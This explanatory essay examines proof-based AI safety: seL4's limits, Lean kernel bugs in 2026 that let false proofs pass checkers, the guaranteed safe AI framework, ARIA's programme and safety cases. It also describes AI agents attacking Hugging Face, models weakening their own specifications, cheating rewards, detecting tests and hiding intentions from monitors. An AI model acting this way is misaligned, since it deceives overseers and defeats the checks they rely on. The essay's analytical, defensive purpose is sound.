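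Better axioms don't always close the gap. If a theory is consistent, a program that searches its proofs for a contradiction is safe because it will never find one, but the theory can't prove this. By the completeness theorem, there is then a nonstandard model in which the search succeeds, but only after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number, which is longer than any attacker can wait.

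The argument from finite states supports the conclusion without Gödel's theorem. If the axioms fully describe a machine with finitely many states and inputs, and no state it can reach is a violation, then a list of the reachable states amounts to a proof, though the list is usually far too long to write down. So Tegmark and Omohundro are right about such a machine if "has no proof" means that no proof of any length exists. But engineers usually know only that they haven't found a proof, which doesn't imply that there is a flaw for an AGI to find.

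Their better argument, which doesn't rely on Gödel, is that without an explicit proof, people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs. But an adversary can equally manipulate the evidence that a chip behaves as its model predicts, and a proof can't replace that evidence.

### What verified software has delivered

Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a fully verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved in 2009 that about 7,500 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. A further proof, finished in November 2012 after 3.5 person-years, showed that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs that don't trust each other.

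Toby Murray, who worked on that second proof, later wrote *BP* with Paul van Oorschot about what such proofs are worth (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018). *BP* explains that the information-flow theorem has substantial conditions. The theorem does not cover timing channels, in which one program signals to another through how long an operation takes. It also assumes that the kernel's mechanism for delivering interrupts is off, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices for events. This is a severe restriction for many users, and a user who only wants separate memory can't drop the condition, because nobody has proved the theorem without it.

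The developers had warned in writing that their proof might miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one. On the processor type the proof covered, the kernel failed to clear a small piece of state when it switched between programs, and one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The theorem was still true of the model, which left out this state. The team then used a more detailed model of the processor to establish by proof whether any similar state remained.

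Murray and van Oorschot use cases like this to distinguish a proof, which is a deductive statement about a model, from "this computer is secure", which is an inductive claim about the world that observations can refute. Two well-known hardware attacks show the difference. In a row-hammer attack, the attacker changes one memory cell by repeatedly accessing others nearby, although practically every model of a computer assumes that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Spectre exploits processors that guess the result of a check and start on the next instructions before the check finishes. Code that correctly refuses to read past the end of a list can therefore still leave traces of such a read. Before Spectre was disclosed in January 2018, a careful verifier could have proved that this code leaves no traces, using a model that nobody had reason to doubt.

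This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, in which he wanted "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible (Tegmark, 2023). A proof can establish this only if its axioms include every physical effect an attacker could exploit, and designers may not know them all, just as the designers of ordinary memory chips didn't know about row-hammer.

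The seL4 proof still saves an auditor much of the work. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, explained in 2009 that the proof takes the C code "out of the equation", so anyone looking for an attack has to look at the assumptions. But understanding the result also takes effort. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to lecture on it. Meanwhile, in February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

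Modifying a system to make it easier to prove secure can also make it worse. Researchers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added an extra message so that standard proof techniques would work. Murray and van Oorschot point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the message stops a real attack or only makes the proof easier, and that everyone who adopts the modified version takes on the extra overhead.

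In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues systematically searched for errors in three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay in agreement, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. This is quite a good record for the proofs, but it suggests that an adversary would look first at the parts they don't cover.

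### Proofs that AI systems write

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered the two really hard steps to be writing verifiable code and proving it correct. They reported that the share of Metamath's theorems that automatic provers could prove had risen from 56.5 per cent in 2020 to 82.6 per cent in 2022, and they hoped that AI would soon prove the rest.

AI has become much better at producing mathematical proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, by an unreleased model that had received roughly 4,000 problems. According to Kang and Kim, the catalogue of these formal proofs lists its own review status as unchecked, so people still have to confirm that the formal statements are the ones the mathematicians meant.

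Success at proving conjectures is only indirect evidence of success at verifying software. Proofs about programs tend to be longer and more tedious than proofs in number theory, which probably makes them suitable for a machine. A bigger difference is that mathematicians have usually agreed for years on what a famous conjecture says, whereas a new program needs a new specification that nobody has spent years checking for mistakes.

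One program with proofs in Lean, for example, had two bugs, both outside the proved code. The first let a hostile input put the program out of service, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. Fonseca and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in software with human-written proofs.

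Letting the AI write the specification as well would be risky, since a weaker specification is easier to prove. An AI that wrote its own specification for a compression program could submit a program that returns every file unchanged, with a short, valid proof. Even people who write specifications carefully may overlook something. Tegmark and Omohundro think it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But anyone who logs in with a stolen password satisfies that specification, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 harvested credentials there.

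### False proofs that passed the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. An incorrect theorem has no valid proof, but the gate relies on a program to check whether a proof is valid. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems repeatedly found ways to make Lean, one such program, accept false proofs.

The part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid is its kernel. For proofs that may be dishonest, the developers recommend a tool named comparator, which keeps the submitted code in a sandbox while it checks the proof. Lean's documentation explains that comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel in another programming language. The release notes describe five errors in the kernel or the software under it:

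| Version with the repair | Who found the error | What could still have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.34.0 (14 September), record of equal expressions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 4.34.0, test for logical statements | The same | Probably lean4lean, another independent kernel, but not nanoda |
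| 4.34.0, overflowing counter | The same | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The July 22 error mattered least. Lean's developers note that an attacker could exploit it only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The next one got past comparator. On 25 July Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The conjecture has been open for almost a century. The kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated data types. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction on 28 July and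 that they had a repair within an hour of the report.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda doesn't have the same bug, but Lean's release notes explain that it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof can exploit both.

A second checker helps much less against an adversary than against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one bad proof in a million. But an adversary who knows a bug in each can write a bad proof that both accept every time. More checkers still make the attack harder, since the adversary needs a bug in every one.

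Two of the September errors came from features that save time or memory. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it kept a record of the pairs it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal too. But its equality test is incomplete, so a direct comparison of A with C could fail, and the result depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A crafted input used this to create a definition whose parts disagreed, and derived a contradiction from it. The other error was in the overflowing counter, which counts the references to an object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its 32-bit limit, corrupt the object and get a false proof accepted.

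An error outside the kernel can have a similar effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short proof that Lean displayed with the same marks as a correct one. It exploits a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text. The security company found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 describe the fault as a mismatch between the function's logical model and its behaviour when it runs, so in this case the gap between model and system was inside the proof software.

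According to those notes, the three kernel and runtime errors need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people checking their own work. Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind proofs from an untrusted AI much more capable than the models of 2026.

The developers have repaired all these errors and added further checks, and after the July errors they promised to invest in more independent kernels. By late November 2026, the public test site Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers and had tried each on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen rejected all 97, including the official kernel and nanoda. Running several checkers takes little computing time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest checker needs about one minute. However, many of the 15 were written with knowledge of the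 same past errors, and passing the 97 tests doesn't show that a checker would reject a new kind of invalid proof.

Kang and Kim also suggest proving the kernel correct in another theory and keeping it small enough for people to check. Metamath goes furthest in keeping the checker small, at 300 lines. But large proofs need a fast checker, and developers are tempted to add features like the faulty record of equal expressions to gain speed.

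### What has become cheaper

The effort of finding proofs has fallen the most. Almost nobody verified software, mainly because proofs took so much effort to find and changing one line of code can invalidate a large part of an existing proof. An AI that can repair the proof after every change would remove much of this obstacle. The OpenAI manuscripts suggest that this is within reach for a good deal of ordinary code, though they don't show how much effort it would take for a system the size of seL4. Checking proofs already took little effort, and a user can now add several independent checkers with little more.

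Deciding what to prove has not become easier in the same way. An AI can suggest specifications and look for counterexamples, but someone still has to read each specification and judge whether it excludes the harms that matter. If AI produces proofs much faster, this reading may well become the bottleneck. Someone also has to compare the formal model of the processor with the actual hardware. Researchers learned how much such models had left out only through outside discoveries such as Spectre.

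In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what matters most for protecting AI systems. Respondents considered it useful to formally verify security properties, such as that an AI can't copy itself or its data out of a system, but ranked this ninth in importance. They ranked two kinds of protective hardware higher, with secure enclaves for running models fourth and tamper-resistant modules for storing model weights eighth.

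The hardware is probably the largest cost in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. They give no estimate, but they ask how much human survival is worth and mention 1 trillion and 50 trillion dollars. Their plan needs a global standard that requires every maker of sufficiently powerful chips to build in the gate. A rogue developer could get around the standard with enough chips that lack the gate, so the chips already in use would have to wear out or be replaced.

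## Guaranteed safe AI and the attempt to prove things about effects in the world

The hardware gate that Tegmark and Omohundro propose could check that a program never loses a byte, but a proof that the program's outputs don't harm people also needs a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a general framework for such proofs. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell.

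Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about a system's effects in the world mainly because they think testing can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do great damage. Testers may miss a fault, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

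They accept that tests can also produce numbers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate is optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without one. The estimate also stops applying if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

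### The three parts

A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a specification and a verifier. Let π be the AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the AI injures somebody within a year. The verifier V calculates or estimates this number and returns a range. The system passes if the whole range is acceptable:

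V(π, m) ⊆ permitted values.

If the permitted values run from 0 to 0.001 and the verifier returns a range of 0.0002 to 0.0006, the system passes. If it returns 0 to 0.1, the system fails, even though the true value may be within the permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like the public to deliberate about which risks to permit.

The world model returns a set of distributions because nobody can put a sensible probability on some things, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a chemical leads to an injury with probability 0.0001 if a careful laboratory buys it and 0.2 if the buyer means harm. If one buyer in 1,000 means harm, the average risk is about 0.0003, which is within the limit of 0.001. If the model gives no probability for the kind of buyer, the verifier has to check both cases, and the risk of 0.2 is far above the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest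 modelling people without such probabilities, because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate.

As with proof-carrying code, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

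| Part | Scale | An example near the bottom | An example near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Level 4: a model with a formal proof that it agrees with the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0–7 | Level 1: a panel of people judges safety by intuition | Level 6: experts write out a comprehensive safety property by hand |
| Verifier | 0–10 | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

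The top level for world models uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The compression program's formula, decompress(compress(d)) = d, comes close to this. At level 3, experts audit the whole model. The Bayesian oracle would provide a model at about level 2, where a learning system proposes explanations of the data and people check that the system gives enough weight to the theories scientists already hold.

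A level 3 specification covers a limited property that people can write down fairly easily. A level 7 specification would encode everything people want in every context, which Goertzel thought was too fuzzy to put into a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the specification to have an upper limit, so that an AI can satisfy it completely and has no reason to keep seeking more.

In their view, only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Suppose a machine can receive a million different orders. A level 6 verifier tests orders in a sequence that would eventually include all of them, but it gives no figure for how many remain untested. A level 8 verifier gives that figure, so after 900,000 different orders without a fault, its users know that at most 100,000 orders are bad and that an order picked at random is bad with probability at most 10 per cent. This bound gives little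 protection against an adversary, who may deliberately pick one of the remaining 100,000.

A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure within the world model. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the bound is 0. At level 10, people can also follow the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for a formal proof because a short program can check it.

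The framework is broader than its name suggests, because its definition can be met by a proof certificate, a probability bound, a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, or "other comparable assurance".

Errors in the world model weaken all of these guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved in the model holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99 per cent for ten steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a short period, watching for observations that contradict the model, and switching to a simpler backup controller if any appear. A self-driving car would need such a backup, because turning off its controller on a motorway isn't safe.

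### An order for DNA

One of the paper's applications is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences useful for human health. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. For each sequence, an AI that the paper calls a "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit.

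Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a customer orders a sequence for a new protein. Biologists have three plausible theories about how the protein behaves in the body, and the world model includes all three. The risk is one in a hundred million under the first theory, one in three million under the second and one in 50,000 under the third. The verifier returns a range that includes one in 50,000, so the machine refuses the order. If an experiment later rules out the third theory, the highest remaining risk is one in three million, and the machine can accept the order.

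The hard part is getting those three numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics couldn't provide them, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people can't deduce from physical laws and would have to infer from observations.

The specification also needs a definition of harm, and the paper sketches one. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment that leaves a patient with a quality of life of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another treatment would have achieved 0.9. The doctor did harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The definition doesn't set the default, so the designers still have to make that moral judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting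 point, and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

### The case against complete models

In 2024 a critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued that such guarantees won't be available in the near term for most of the threats that matter. The critic first said that a proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make smallpox, would be very valuable even without advanced AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, the critic reasoned, we would already know of several, and there are none.

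The closest example the critic could find was the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. Missions to Mars have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

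The critic also argued that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a speech or in an email to a stranger, so a designer who wants to rule out disinformation can't tell whose minds to model. Disinformation is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

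A perfect model would still need data about the present state of the world. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

The critic concluded that engineers can get estimates about the physical world, as they do for bridges, but not guarantees. An estimate that a synthesizer will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. The critic also expected that AI, including AGI, would not remove these obstacles until it was too late.

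### What the replies settle

A commenter replied that the critic had attacked a version of the proposal that nobody had made. The commenter agreed that simulating human bodies would be impossible, but said the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, for instance, synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The commenter also complained that the critic had conflated Dalrymple and colleagues' framework with the stronger claims of Tegmark and Omohundro.

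Both sides can point to the paper, because it contains a narrow proposal and a broad one. These rules for a synthesizer need very different proofs:

| Rule | What the proof has to describe | Harmful orders it may let through | Harmless orders it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nothing on a list of known pathogens | The machine and the list | Anything harmful that isn't on the list | Few |
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine and the list | Only those that someone approved by mistake | Everything new |
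| Make a sequence only if its risk is below a limit | Biology, and what customers do | Those whose risk the model underestimates | Those that the model can't judge |

Existing software methods could handle the first two rules, and the critic's numbers about cells and brains are irrelevant to them. But an AI that designs new pathogens would defeat the first rule, and the second would make the machine useless for much research. The critic has a strong case against the third rule, which is the application the paper describes.

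Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, also anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer first that a world model can include its own uncertainty and overestimate the danger where it is uncertain. This is a good answer to the demand for complete models, because an engineer can show that a lift's cable will hold by assuming that every passenger is very heavy, without simulating the passengers. The same method handles missing data by covering every state the world might be in. But it works only when the worst case is tolerable. The worst case for an unfamiliar DNA sequence is a lethal virus, so using a cautious model would mean rejecting nearly every new sequence.

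Their second answer is that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would show that accurate enough models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the verifier must bound the effects of every output it lets through.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a regulator can challenge each assumption once it is stated. But it doesn't show that a formal model is always the best way to reach a safe decision. For example, people can decide not to build a machine even if they haven't modelled what it would do.

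Part of the disagreement is only about the word "guarantee". The critic took the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero in the physical world, and called anything less an estimate. In the framework, a proof that the risk is below 1 per cent in a stated model counts as a quantitative guarantee. Both sides could agree that the risk is below 1 per cent if the model is right, and that no proof shows that the model is right. The critic also accepted that people might obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, which is close to approving a system for a limited time and monitoring it. The word still matters, because people who hear "guaranteed safe" may not ask about the model.

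The other disagreements are about feasibility, which definitions can't settle. Nobody knows whether biologists can build a model that gives useful bounds for new sequences, or collect the data it would need. The critic's prediction about AI looks half right so far. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, as the OpenAI manuscripts of October 2026 suggest, but this doesn't fill the gaps in what we know about human cells.

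### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest public attempt to build the framework described here. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the framework's first author, led the programme when it started in 2024. ARIA wanted the programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

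The programme originally had three technical areas. The first, called scaffolding, was to produce a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second covered machine learning and the third applications. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA was still looking for a single team to lead the machine-learning work in June 2025, with a budget of £18 million.

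ARIA cancelled that area later in the year. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, now directs the programme. Her revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the new plan. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from adapting models to building tools for them. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

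The revised programme has two areas, applications and an ambitious set of tools. Ammann wants one mathematical language that can combine many kinds of existing model, from differential equations to descriptions of software. She also wants a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof, so that many AI agents can work on one large model in parallel. A third group of tooling projects would help people write and audit specifications, and a fourth studies whose preferences the specifications should reflect.

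For systems such as power grids, a complete proof may be too hard to find directly, so the programme is interested in certificates that are hard to find but easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a number that falls at every step and so shows that a system settles down. Suppose x and y measure how far two quantities in a grid are from their targets, and that each second the controller changes x to 0.5x + 2y and y to 0.5y. The sum |x| + |y| won't do, because it rises from 1 to 2.5 when x starts at 0 and y at 1. But let W = |x| + 5|y|. One second later,

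W is at most 0.5|x| + 2|y| + 2.5|y| = 0.5|x| + 4.5|y|, which is at most 0.9 times the old W.

W therefore falls by at least 10 per cent every second, and if W starts at 10, x always stays between -10 and 10. The weight 5 takes some searching to find but only one line to check. In realistic systems, a neural network could search for such values and a small, trusted program would check them. The proof would still be about the equations, so engineers would have to establish that the grid obeys them.

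Applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explained that information technology gives quicker feedback than other fields, and that general AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. There was also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme that Kathleen Fisher led before becoming ARIA's chief executive. The programme's verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

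So far the programme has funded a lot of research but has fewer finished products to show for it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work at universities in Tallinn, Manchester and Kent. The agency also supported six teams working on the social questions, and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. These projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In May 2026 the thesis still described the toolkit as yet to be built, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

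The change of plan partly supports the critic. In cybersecurity, the world model only needs to cover programs, hardware and what an attacker can do, so the programme can start without a model of human biology or society. Models of epidemics and the climate remain on the programme's list of possible applications, but Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check these for consistency instead of correctness. Such a check can show that a model of an epidemic is free of contradictions, but not that it predicts the epidemic.

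The new plan is also less ambitious about making AI itself safe. In the original plan, a gatekeeper was to stand between a powerful AI and the world. In the new one, AI helps build secure systems, which would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. This may well be a better use of the money, but it would not show that any particular AI is safe.

### Safety cases

Developers of the largest models have to decide whether to train and release them while no proof of this kind exists. A common proposal is that they write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developers of the most capable models, who should be able to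 explain why they think a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

A safety case can use any kind of evidence. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe", and breaks it into smaller claims that people can support separately. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into categories. A developer might argue that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, and support this with tests of its abilities. A proof can support one of the smaller claims, so a guaranteed safe system would also have a safety case, with a theorem as a central part of it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a quantitative safety case, and allow both empirical and theoretical arguments.

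The weak point is often how the safeguards work together. Adding a monitor to a sandbox, like adding a second proof checker, helps much less if a model that can defeat one can also defeat the other. The developer therefore needs to show that the layers fail independently, which testing each layer alone doesn't do.

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines have three parts, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

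- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalize models that exploit their test environment, and track whether models can tell that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from monitors.
- **Containment.** Developers should use models from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, and close the gaps they find.
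- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on duty and pause the run automatically. Developers should store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

None of these measures requires a theorem, and most are ways of finding faults or limiting damage. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged difficulty in making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's release or its use inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that following them fully would put the field far ahead of where it was, but didn't know whether that would be enough.

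By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the training systems are cut off from the live internet and that teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of them. It also concludes from the Hugging Face attack that a developer shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone.

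A sandbox is nevertheless one of the few items in these guidelines that suits a proof. Its specification can be as simple as "no message leaves the cluster", and its world model needs to cover only programs, processors and network equipment. This is why ARIA's new projects could include the containment of AI agents. The claim that a model won't deceive its users has no comparable formal specification, so the developer can rely only on tests, monitoring and judgement.
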